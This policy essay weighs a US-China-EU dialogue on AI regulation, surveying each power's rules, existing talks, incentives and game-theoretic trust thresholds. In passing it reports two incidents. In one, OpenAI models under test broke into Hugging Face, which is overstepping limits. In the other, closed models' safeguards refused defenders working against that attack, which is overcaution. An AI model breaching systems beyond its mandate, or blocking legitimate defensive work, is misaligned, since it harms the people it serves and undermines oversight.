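# A US-China-EU dialogue on technology regulation: incentives, distrust, choice of format and first agenda

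## The three powers, their AI rules and the talks they already hold

A US-China-EU dialogue on technology regulation would be a regular exchange among the three powers about how each governs advanced technology. In practice that now means artificial intelligence (AI), including its military use. No such dialogue exists. Each pair has held its own talks, usually without the third.

The case for a dialogue among these three starts with their economic size. The EU had the world's second-largest economy in 2024, behind the US and ahead of China. Goods trade between the US and China came to $414 billion in 2025, and trade between the EU and the US to €1.77 trillion. Based on these figures, Kerry Brown (2026), in *Europe is caught in a squeeze between the US and China*, speaks of a "G3" instead of the "G2" of Washington and Beijing. The three are less evenly matched in AI. Euronews' *US vs China*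 (2026) describes two rival AI blocs and a Europe that lacks the chips, infrastructure and models to compete with either on equal terms. The EU does have a large market and the only comprehensive AI law of the three.

### How each of them regulates AI

That law, the AI Act, has been in force since August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, distinguishes four levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the mass scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The newest ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. High-risk uses, such as credit scoring and sorting job applications, will require risk assessment, activity logs, documentation and human oversight before a product goes on sale. Chatbots and deepfakes are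 subject to disclosure rules. Most other AI in use today, including spam filters and video games, is subject to no new rules.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large systems on which companies build chatbots and other products, and these rules matter most for talks with Washington and Beijing. Providers must document their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, which explains the Act, says that the law presumes a "systemic risk" in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations (arithmetic steps). Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include help with biological or nuclear attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. The Act covers any company that places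 a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. American and Chinese developers with European customers are therefore already subject to EU rules on some of the dangers that a dialogue would discuss.

The high-risk rules were due in August 2026 but have been delayed to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the Council of the EU, where member governments sit. The preamble of the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original date of August 2025.

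Article 2(3) of the Act exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted by the legal site Verfassungsblog. *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bases the exemption on the EU treaty article that leaves national security to member states and on the fact that public international law already governs defence. The exemption's limits are less clear than its wording suggests because, as Verfassungsblog warns, national security and ordinary public security are hard to tell apart in practice. The EU would therefore enter a three-way dialogue with extensive rules for civilian AI but none under the Act for military AI.

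China has no single AI law. A September 2026 comparison by the news site Domino Theory describes a patchwork of measures under several agencies, an approach the Chinese policy scholar Xue Lan calls "agile governance". A 2021 framework tells companies that their algorithms must promote Core Socialist Values. Rules on deepfakes from 2022 require service providers to identify users, label content and dispel rumours. Interim measures from 2023 make providers of generative AI responsible for their content and require them to submit every model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for content security tests before the public can use it. Separate measures cover the labelling of training data, which helps keep politically sensitive material out of a model's output. Much of the purpose is to protect children and the elderly from fraud and manipulation, and all the measures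 involve control of content. China's pre-release check is stricter than those of the other two powers, but it tests content, which is different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The US has no general AI statute either, and federal policy has changed with the president. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers to give the government safety test results before releasing a model. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing red tape. At the end of that year, another order sought to stop state laws from contradicting a "minimally burdensome" federal policy, though an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. According to Domino Theory, the administration changed its approach because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a model able to exploit security flaws in software. An order of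 June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers let the government test models for up to 30 days. Critics object that the evaluation method is secret, that the administration has cut staff at the agencies involved, and that the process covers only closed models. It therefore leaves out China's open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The US also uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling or giving access to technology abroad, above all AI chips.

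The US administration now calls AI "super intelligence", so in American documents from late 2026 the term does not mean AI beyond human ability. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that President Xi Jinping had agreed to the term.

All three powers have something called testing, but it differs in each. In the EU, a developer must evaluate its own model for systemic risk. In China, a regulator checks content before release. In the US, the government examines closed models if the developer volunteers them. An official proposing "common testing" would have to specify which kind she meant.

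Broad principles are easier to agree on. Shortly before their September 2026 talks on AI, Washington and Beijing signed the Carolina Principles at a meeting of G20 ministers in Chapel Hill. The principles discourage AI-specific legislation and call for governments to apply existing sector rules first, but China has been issuing AI-specific measures for five years. The text makes an exception for "novel considerations", which presumably let Beijing sign without changing anything at home.

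### Three sets of two-way talks

The EU and the US once had the most elaborate channel, the Trade and Technology Council, which they set up in June 2021. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), calls it their main format for cooperation on new technologies. Reuters listed ten working groups at the launch, including one on technology standards, which covered AI, and others on export controls, investment screening and the governance of large platforms. It also reported that one purpose was to compete with China, so the Council would be a poor basis for a three-way dialogue.

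The Trade and Technology Council's sixth high-level meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, brought together the US secretaries of state and commerce, the US trade representative and three members of the Commission. Baccini, in *The EU-US Trade and Technology Council bear fruit*, reported a pause afterwards for elections on both sides. Table.Media called the meeting the last "for the time being", and the Council lapsed once Trump returned to office. A separate EU-US dialogue on China and the Indo-Pacific also lapsed in 2025, according to Brown. Much of the relationship has since centred on tariffs. The EU and Washington issued a joint statement in August 2025, and two regulations put the EU's promised tariff cuts into law in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU.

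Brussels and Beijing also have a channel for digital rules, the EU-China High-level Digital Dialogue, but have rarely used it. Digital Watch's *European Commission and China hold second high-level digital dialogue* dates it to 2020. Margrethe Vestager, for the Commission, and Vice-Premier Liu He held the first session online, and the European Commission's *EU-China* lists AI and technical standards among its topics. The next session did not take place until September 2023, in Beijing, amid a dispute over an EU investigation into Chinese subsidies for electric cars, as Reuters (2023) reported. AI was again on the agenda, along with platform regulation, flows of industrial data and the safety of goods sold online (European Commission, *EU-China*, 2023).

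In much of that second session, each side explained its rules to the other. Věra Jourová, the Commission vice-president who co-chaired it, spoke of engaging China in "designing effective governance at the multilateral level", and in the same talks raised a UN report on the use of AI against human rights in Xinjiang, according to ANSA (2023). Brown writes that Beijing and Brussels are "on the same page" about the benefits and threats of AI. That seems too strong, because Jourová raised Xinjiang in the talks and because EU rules ban social scoring while Chinese rules prescribe socialist values.

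The EU-China summits rank above the digital dialogue. The Council of the EU's *25th EU-China summit* (2025) records that European Council President António Costa and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen met Xi and later Premier Li Qiang at the July 2025 summit in Beijing. In 2026 the two sides focused mostly on trade. Ng's *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions* (2026) reported a new consultation mechanism with working groups on the trade and investment balance, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization. None of the groups is dedicated to AI, but Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat whom Ng interviewed, expects the export control talks to cover AI and semiconductors. Euronews' *EU’s China trade breakthrough risks taking pressure off Beijing* (2026) reported that the two sides had a trade deal by October, which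 eased fears of a trade war.

The current channel between Washington and Beijing is called an "AI dialogue" in Euronews' *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026).

### The summit that has never happened

Brown observed in June 2026 that there has never been "a proper high-level Europe, China and US trilateral summit", and thought this was unlikely to change. Brown argues that the three powers keep their relations with one another separate, almost always at Europe's expense. In one of Brown's examples, Trump called it "very dangerous" for Britain to do business with Beijing when the British prime minister visited China in January 2026. Trump went to Beijing himself in May with a large technology delegation.

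The months since have brought no sign of three-way talks. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the economist Alicia García Herrero (2026) concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* that Europe was still not part of the conversation. The October trade deal was between Brussels and Beijing. In Shenzhen in November, it was again Trump and Xi who set out opposing views of AI rules, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. News coverage cannot prove that no three-way talks took place, but a summit of these three would be hard to miss.

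The word "proper" matters in Brown's sentence, because American, Chinese and EU representatives do meet at the G20, along with many others. The Commission's own account of its AI diplomacy lists the G20 and names the US, but not China, among its bilateral partners on AI. The list of partners ends in "etc.", so China's omission proves little.

### Kinds of talks

Governments use the word "dialogue" loosely, but strictly it means a regular exchange of information and views in which neither side makes its conduct conditional on the other's. The 2023 session in Beijing mostly fits this definition, since the EU did not offer to change the AI Act and China did not offer to change its content tests. In a negotiation, such as trade talks, each side offers something in return for something else. A government can join a dialogue without conceding anything, but to negotiate it needs something to trade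 and a way to tell whether the other side has delivered.

A meeting held to exchange views can turn into a negotiation within an afternoon. Before the US-China talks of September 2026, Domino Theory raised the possibility that a meeting on AI safety would turn into an argument over American export controls and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. Either complaint could lead to bargaining, but a delegation instructed only to exchange views cannot make a deal.

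Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, and the most senior are high-level meetings between heads of state or government, or ministers who can make commitments on their behalf. Track 1.5 talks bring together outside experts and officials, who often attend in a private capacity. Track 2 talks are for outside experts only. Only officials can bind their governments, but they tend to stay close to their instructions, while experts can explore ideas that no ministry has approved.

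Meetings do not always fit the labels. In September 2026 the EU's Economic and Social Committee and its Chinese counterpart, both advisory bodies, held a non-binding round table in Hangzhou. According to *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung* (王, 2026), a report on a Chinese state news site, participants called for closer cross-border cooperation on AI governance and said that no country could manage the risks alone. The bodies are official, but their members include business and civil society representatives, so the round table falls somewhere around Track 1.5.

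Governments can discuss AI rules in three main formats, which can overlap. A three-party format includes the US, China and the EU as full participants. General talks have a broad or open agenda and any number of parties. In a narrow technical exchange, specialists discuss a short list of named risks and how to test for and reduce them.

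## What each side gains and risks by talking

The format that suits a government depends on what it wants from the talks and what it fears losing. The US and China both want to discuss AI risks, though for different reasons, while the EU mainly wants to be included.

### Washington: fewer shared dangers, same lead

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the talks with China, and his statements are the clearest guide to US aims. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, he described the purpose as keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Beijing can easily share that aim, since a criminal gang with a strong hacking model could attack a bank in either country. By September, Bessent was also speaking of "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", in a statement that Curi and Caputo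 published in *Scoop* (2026). By "bifurcation" he presumably meant a split into two incompatible technical systems.

In a November speech, Bessent also spoke of preventing misunderstandings. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists what he expected from the dialogue: an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, human judgment in command of the technology, and a direct channel for warning of serious incidents. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing has said such a channel is needed because one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This danger became more plausible in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Had they broken into a Chinese network instead, Beijing would have had to judge quickly whether the US government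 was behind it.

The US also has an economic interest in China's cyber defences. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites two scholars who point out that a cyberattack halting much of Chinese manufacturing would have global effects. Others value the talks as a source of intelligence. Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". Chu added that a government which shuts itself out cannot understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

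The main risk for Washington is political. Two weeks before Xi's September visit, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026). An administration that describes the race this way can be accused of weakness when it offers to share testing methods with its rival. Bessent's answer in May was that American strength made the talks possible. He doubted that there would be any AI discussions if China were ahead, and promised to put in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then "roll those out to the world", as The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported. This argument may reassure Americans, but it is a very bad one to make to Beijing.

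### Beijing: equal standing and a say in the rules

James Lewis argues in Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues' *AI Safety* (2026), a set of short comments from a Washington think tank, that Xi wants to reassert China's status as a peer of the US and to win concessions while giving up as little as possible. A regular dialogue on AI gives China some of that status whatever is on the agenda. For the first round of talks, in 2024, China put its Foreign Ministry's North America department in charge and gave the agencies that regulate technology a supporting role. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance.

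Beijing also wants a say in the rules. In July 2026 it launched the World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Talks with Washington give China a hearing with the United States, which is not among them. The talks also give China a public platform. At the White House in September, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", which, as Roytburg notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), lets Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

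Looser US export controls on chips were among Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg. But the controls were not part of the AI talks that preceded the summit, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Beijing has had more success in the trade talks, where it can offer rare earths, the metals that American carmakers and arms manufacturers need. A key part of the trade truce is that China keeps some of its limits on rare earth exports suspended while the US keeps postponing some chip restrictions, as 张 (2026) explains in *中美谈的大事，欧洲也很想上桌*, a Chinese commentary on Europe's absence from the talks. So there is little sign yet that talking about AI safety gets China any relief from technology restrictions.

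Beijing most fears having to accept American definitions of danger. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation, but says that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the US alone defines. If the two governments adopted an American test and Chinese models failed it, Washington would have an argument for banning them. Nearly all Chinese models are open-source, so a shared finding that open models are too risky would hurt Chinese developers far more than American ones. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, expect Beijing to see any such pressure as a backdoor attempt to hold back its industry.

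Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says that Chinese strategists tend to distrust agreements with a technologically superior partner, partly because of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, which quotes him, some in China also suspect that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets, a suspicion that Chu's remark about exploiting vulnerabilities is unlikely to have eased.

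Beijing has a separate reason to refuse a slowdown. García Herrero argues that China is closing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity generation much faster than the US, so it would be accepting limits just as its advantages begin to matter. This argument does not apply to a dialogue that sets no limits on development.

### How Mythos changed the calculation

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company decided against a general release and gave access to large technology firms, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation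 and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic later extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the effort to restart US-China talks. It made the danger concrete in Washington, where the Treasury began working with the 11 largest US banks to patch their systems. Bessent expected similar jumps in capability from Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic warned that such abilities would soon spread, potentially to people with no interest in using them safely. A lead over China cannot prevent that, because American companies control only their own models. Washington therefore had a new reason to talk to Beijing, which regulates the main foreign developers.

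Beijing saw Mythos as both a possible weapon and a means of defence it could not access. In *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, Stan (2026) contrasts China's public support for open AI with its private fear of one closed American model. Chinese officials worried about attacks and asked why Anthropic refused them access even for ordinary purposes, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026). They also drew up possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted against Chinese ones.

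A representative of a Chinese think tank had already pressed Anthropic staff for access to the model at a closed Track 2 meeting in Singapore, and the staff had refused. US officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House National Security Council was alarmed, according to a New York Times story summarised in Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

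Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing did not explain why it included no Chinese institutions, but the company's earlier policy would have ruled them out. Since September 2025 it has refused to sell to organisations that are more than half owned by companies based in China, wherever they operate. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that these companies could use Anthropic's models to train competitors. The Glasswing announcement also names China among the states behind cyberattacks and says that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead". Anthropic was therefore unlikely to give China its best hacking model. In June the US government also restricted foreign access to that model's successor, Mythos 5.

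The exclusion also hurts the US. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic says it chose partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Some Chinese companies would surely meet that standard. They benefit when Glasswing partners repair software used worldwide, such as Linux, but nobody in the programme is checking purely Chinese systems. Even friendly defenders can be locked out. Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that when his team tried to use closed American models against the summer's attack, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they turned to an open Chinese model.

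Chinese interest in talks predated Mythos. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving official AI talks, and in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Mythos made the subject urgent for the US and Chinese governments at the same time. Singer (2026), a Carnegie researcher, wrote in May that "there will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," but that it was a much better time than 2024.

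### Brussels and the N-2 problem

The EU was not part of this calculation. García Herrero calls its position "N-2", meaning every country except the two that matter most in advanced AI. Europe belongs to this group despite its large economy because it is far behind in computing power and frontier models. If the September summit is a guide, she expects the US and China to manage AI incidents between themselves. The US would lead a club of allies and China a club of developing countries, while the EU would be left "regulating products it does not make".

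García Herrero points out that the AI Act already contains much of what the heads of American AI companies have asked governments for, including model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds. In September, von der Leyen endorsed slowing frontier AI development, but neither the Act nor her endorsement had any visible effect on Trump and Xi.

If the United States and China settle the terms without the EU, it could miss warnings that the two governments give each other. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents to the EU, but it cannot make either government pass on a warning it received from the other. Developers everywhere might also design for common US-Chinese testing methods, which would make the EU's requirements an extra burden.

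The EU's bargaining position is weak, and not only on AI. Its deficit in goods trade with China reached about €234 billion in the first seven months of 2026, according to 张, who also quotes García Herrero as saying that on rare earths the US would negotiate for Europe and Europe would pay. The EU still has an interest in good relations between the US and China. Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission vice-president, said he hoped for a deal in September because a trade war between them pushes Chinese goods towards Europe. A year earlier, MERICS, a German research institute on China, had described Europe's dilemma as being caught in the middle if the conflict resumes and left aside if the two keep making deals.

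The AI Office can investigate and fine American and Chinese developers, and companies that earn money in Europe have reason to care. García Herrero therefore goes too far in comparing European AI rules to "a customs regime for other people's technology". The comparison fits open-weight models better, since anyone can download them whether or not the developer does business in the EU. The EU thus has some leverage over companies but little over the American and Chinese governments. Joining talks could even put its rules at risk, because both governments have signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific laws like the EU's.

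### The audiences at home

When the US, China and the EU negotiate, each needs a deal that is acceptable at home as well as to the other two. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators look for a deal with each other. At the second, each has to win approval at home, whether through a formal vote or the consent of the people and agencies whose support the deal needs. Putnam called the set of deals that would win this approval a "win-set". Agreement is possible only where the win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make it more likely. But a negotiator with a small win-set can demand more by truthfully saying that nothing less would pass at home. Putnam used the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader signs a deal intending to comply but cannot get it approved.

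In one week in September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and wrote on the morning of the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Bessent had meanwhile proposed the incident channel to Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Roytburg sees a gap between public posture and private diplomacy. In terms of Putnam's two-level game, the two were compatible because an incident channel places no limit on American companies, so Trump could accept it and still reject controls.

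Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Candidates had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and a dialogue with China would do little about any of these. Voters are uneasy about AI (García Herrero cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans opposed building data centres), but they are not demanding talks with Beijing. A dialogue does not need Congress's approval, but Congress matters more if the talks turn into a negotiation. Some members want to write tougher chip controls into law, so a deal that traded chips for safety promises could fail at home.

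China's leaders have a domestic debate to manage, even though they do not face competitive elections. Chinese specialists mostly favour narrow cooperation. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, would build on the 2024 understanding that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, and would discuss terrorist misuse of AI and loss of control over AI agents. China-US Focus describes one camp that thinks an honest dialogue with Trump is possible, because his administration cares more about industry than about security risks, and another that regards the talks as a performance. An exclusive deal with Washington would also be awkward for Xi to explain to China's partners abroad. Cai insists that AI governance must not become a closed club of a few powers, and Pakistan, a founding member of the new Chinese-led organisation, has warned against using safety as a pretext for denying technology to others.

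In Europe the second level has 27 governments. In September, eight of them backed a call at the UN for control of frontier models. The rest were not necessarily opposed, but a Commission negotiator could not have claimed to speak for a united Europe. Member states also keep control of national security, so the Commission cannot make promises about their military AI. Governments have other worries about China too. That same week, German car workers were protesting as Chinese brands expanded in Europe, and a government under that kind of pressure may care more about cars than about AI incidents.

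Each audience can also hear what leaders tell the others. Bessent's promise to spread American values helps him with sceptics at home but strengthens the case of people in China who see the talks as a trap.

### The case against talking at all

Critics in Washington make the serious argument that China, which is behind in advanced AI, gains from anything that delays American action while it catches up. Lewis says that China's past promises to the US have mostly come to nothing. His colleague Elly Rostoum points to a mid-2010s deal in which the two countries agreed to stop hacking each other, and says that any force it may have had is "pretty much gone now". On this view, Beijing gains prestige from a dialogue and gives little in return.

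Talks would give China more time only if they slowed down American companies or delayed American controls. No slowdown has happened, because Trump rejects one with or without China. A delay in controls is more plausible, since the US has postponed some chip restrictions during the trade truce, but China obtained that postponement by using rare earths as leverage. Preparations for the AI talks did not stop Bessent from threatening sanctions in July over the alleged copying of American models. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the tightest possible export controls, as saying that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety".

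Beijing, in turn, suspects the Americans of playing for time. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and tighter export controls, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the call as fearmongering. García Herrero notes that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while the US was still ahead. Both suspicions concern limits on development. Exchanging testing methods without restricting what either side builds would give neither much chance to play for time, although some testing knowledge could also help a developer improve its models.

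Another objection is that talks can replace action. Two governments that do not want to restrain their companies can point to a dialogue as proof that they take the risks seriously. This is a fair worry, because Trump and Xi are both reluctant to slow down. But there is little sign so far that the talks have displaced anything the governments would otherwise have done. A few weeks after agreeing to the dialogue in May, the Trump administration set up its voluntary testing process for new models. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, accepts that talks between such distrustful rivals might seem "a fool's errand" but argues that it would be far more foolish not to test the opening. It also wants the talks to cover the pace of development, which neither president has agreed to.

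Drexel makes a different argument in *Promethean Rivalry*, that by concentrating on catastrophic risks, the US lets China win over other countries with a more hopeful vision of AI. China is offering developing countries open models and a new organisation. It would presumably do so whether or not American and Chinese officials were meeting, so this is a weak reason for Washington to stay away from the talks, though it is a reason to make those countries a better offer.

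The objection that I find hardest to dismiss is about reliability.

Beijing broke off climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and it could do the same with AI talks. Losing a few meetings on testing methods would do Washington little harm. Losing an incident channel would do more, because the two governments would need it most during a political crisis, which is also when Beijing would be most tempted to stop answering.

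## How distrust makes a high-level meeting hard to convene

Before agreeing to a meeting, a government has to judge whether the other side is acting in good faith. One worry, for example, is that Beijing would stop answering an incident channel in a crisis. International relations scholars have studied this problem for decades, mostly in military settings, and much of their reasoning applies to talks on AI.

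### Fear without hostile intent

Governments can observe much of what their rivals do, but they have to infer the reasons. When Washington restricts chip sales, Beijing cannot tell whether the aim is to keep chips out of Chinese weapons or to hold back China's whole economy. When a Chinese company releases a strong AI model, Washington cannot tell how closely the company works with the Chinese state. Even a correct guess may become wrong, because leaders and their aims change.

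In a 1978 article on the "security dilemma", the American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of how two states can become enemies although neither wants a conflict. One state takes a step to protect itself, which leaves a rival less secure. The rival then takes a protective step of its own, which the first state sees as confirmation of its fears. This spiral depends on uncertainty. Yoder and Haynes (2020) point out in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* that states that knew each other's intentions would compete only if their goals really were incompatible.

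A dispute in July 2026 followed this pattern on a small scale. China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned that some versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained a "backdoor" that could send user data to the company's servers. It told users to uninstall those versions or upgrade. Anthropic replied that the function was an experiment to prevent abuse (McCann, 2026, *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute*). The company had since removed it (Bork, *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code*), but the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool. Anthropic could say that it was protecting its product and the Chinese authorities could say that they were protecting users, and both claims could be true.

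Scholars disagree about how often governments can escape the dilemma. Offensive realists hold that a state can almost never be confident of another's motives, so it must assume the worst. Their critics reply that assuming the worst is risky too, since it provokes hostility from governments that might have cooperated.

### Why reassurance has to cost something

Friendly words do little to reduce distrust because a government acting in bad faith would use the same ones. In Shenzhen in November, Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge, the countries were "never going to have a problem" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). He may have meant it, but it was what game theorists call "cheap talk", because he gave up nothing by saying it.

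A costly signal is an act that a party acting in bad faith would lose too much by imitating. One example is cutting forces that are useful mainly for attack, which an aggressor would need. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that trustworthy governments can reassure each other in this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In a 2005 book, Kydd applied the idea to the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev reassured even suspicious Americans by making withdrawals, often unilateral, that an expansionist Soviet leader would not have made.

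Yoder and Haynes give a simple version of Kydd's model, in which two governments each choose whether to cooperate without knowing whether the other is benign or hostile. A benign government prefers to cooperate if the other does too, while a hostile one would rather take advantage of the other's cooperation.

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign government | Payoff to a hostile government |
|---|---|---|
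| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other's cooperation | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits its cooperation | −1 | −1 |

Benign and hostile governments lose equally from being exploited, but only a hostile government gives something up when it passes over a chance to exploit the other side. This difference makes cooperation informative. The governments play two rounds, and the stakes can be lower in the first. If the first-round stakes are too low, a hostile government may cooperate in order to cheat later, and if they are too high, a benign government will not risk cooperating.

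Suppose each government thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is acting in good faith. With these payoffs, the first round separates benign governments from hostile ones if its stakes are between 40% and about 67% of those in the second. At 10%, the range narrows to between 20% and 25% but does not disappear. Kydd therefore concluded that two benign governments can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other at first.

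Yoder and Haynes tested this in a laboratory, where players faced the same incentives. Benign players did identify one another best at intermediate stakes, but they cooperated much less often than the model predicts. Low initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, which the right choice of stakes should have prevented. Laboratory subjects are a poor stand-in for diplomats, who can draw on intelligence reports and years of contact but also have to worry about looking weak in public.

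For AI, the model implies starting with a small step that a government planning to cheat would still lose something by taking. Signing the Carolina Principles was probably not such a step, because it did not require Washington or Beijing to change anything at home. A government would reveal more about its intentions by letting foreign specialists repeat one of its safety tests, because they might expose a false result.

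### What diplomacy can signal about AI

AI adds a difficulty because it might change the balance of power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the US could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power. They think such dominance may not be possible. But fear of it alone could lead a rival to attack first, so they argue that reassuring rivals is in the US's own interest.

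Two obstacles to trust are the "power shift" and "type shift" problems. In the first, a penalty for breaking an agreement might look heavy today but mean little to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. In the second, a restrained government might not stay restrained, either because new people take office or because the prospect of dominance changes the people already there. China might believe everything an American president said about his intentions and still worry about his successor.

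Several familiar signals of restraint fail under these conditions. Spending money up front shows little, because an aggressive government has even more reason than a restrained one to spend money to gain time. Public promises are somewhat credible, since breaking them damages a country's reputation. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the US gained from it, and a dominant country would depend less on its reputation. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a government recovers by keeping its word. The US could, for instance, place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment. They concede that this is far outside normal policy, and even a large deposit might be small compared with the gains from dominance.

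Private diplomatic assurances are weak evidence of intentions because a government can give them whether or not it is sincere, but Patell and Guest still find uses for diplomacy. Repeated contact provides some evidence of a government's priorities. It can draw attention to shared gains, such as progress against disease, and it gives officials the channels they need to negotiate and monitor more demanding commitments. It also lets the US find out whether its assurances are working, which it might otherwise learn too late. Regular meetings particularly help with the type shift problem, the possibility that a government's intentions change, because each one provides fresh evidence. This favours a series of talks over a single summit.

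A dialogue on testing methods needs far less trust than a promise about world domination. Beijing would only have to believe that the next meeting was worth the risk, even if it did not trust the US never to abuse a decisive advantage.

### The trust threshold

That risk can be put in a simple formula. Let G be the gain from attending if the other side is acting in good faith, L the loss if it is not, and p the probability of good faith. Staying away counts as zero. The expected value of attending is then pG − (1 − p)L, which is zero or more when

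p ≥ L / (G + L)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of good faith at which attending is worth the risk. Here are two examples with invented numbers:

| Meeting | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' meeting | 6 | 18 | 18/24 = 0.75 |
| Expert exchange | 2 | 1 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

A government that sees a 50% chance of good faith from the other side should send experts rather than its president, because the expert exchange has an expected value of 0.5 and the leaders' meeting has one of −6. The leaders' meeting becomes the more valuable option only when that probability is above about 81%. Each government's estimate has to exceed its own threshold, so if one puts the probability at 80% and the other at 60%, the experts can meet but the leaders cannot. Including a third government would add more such judgements.

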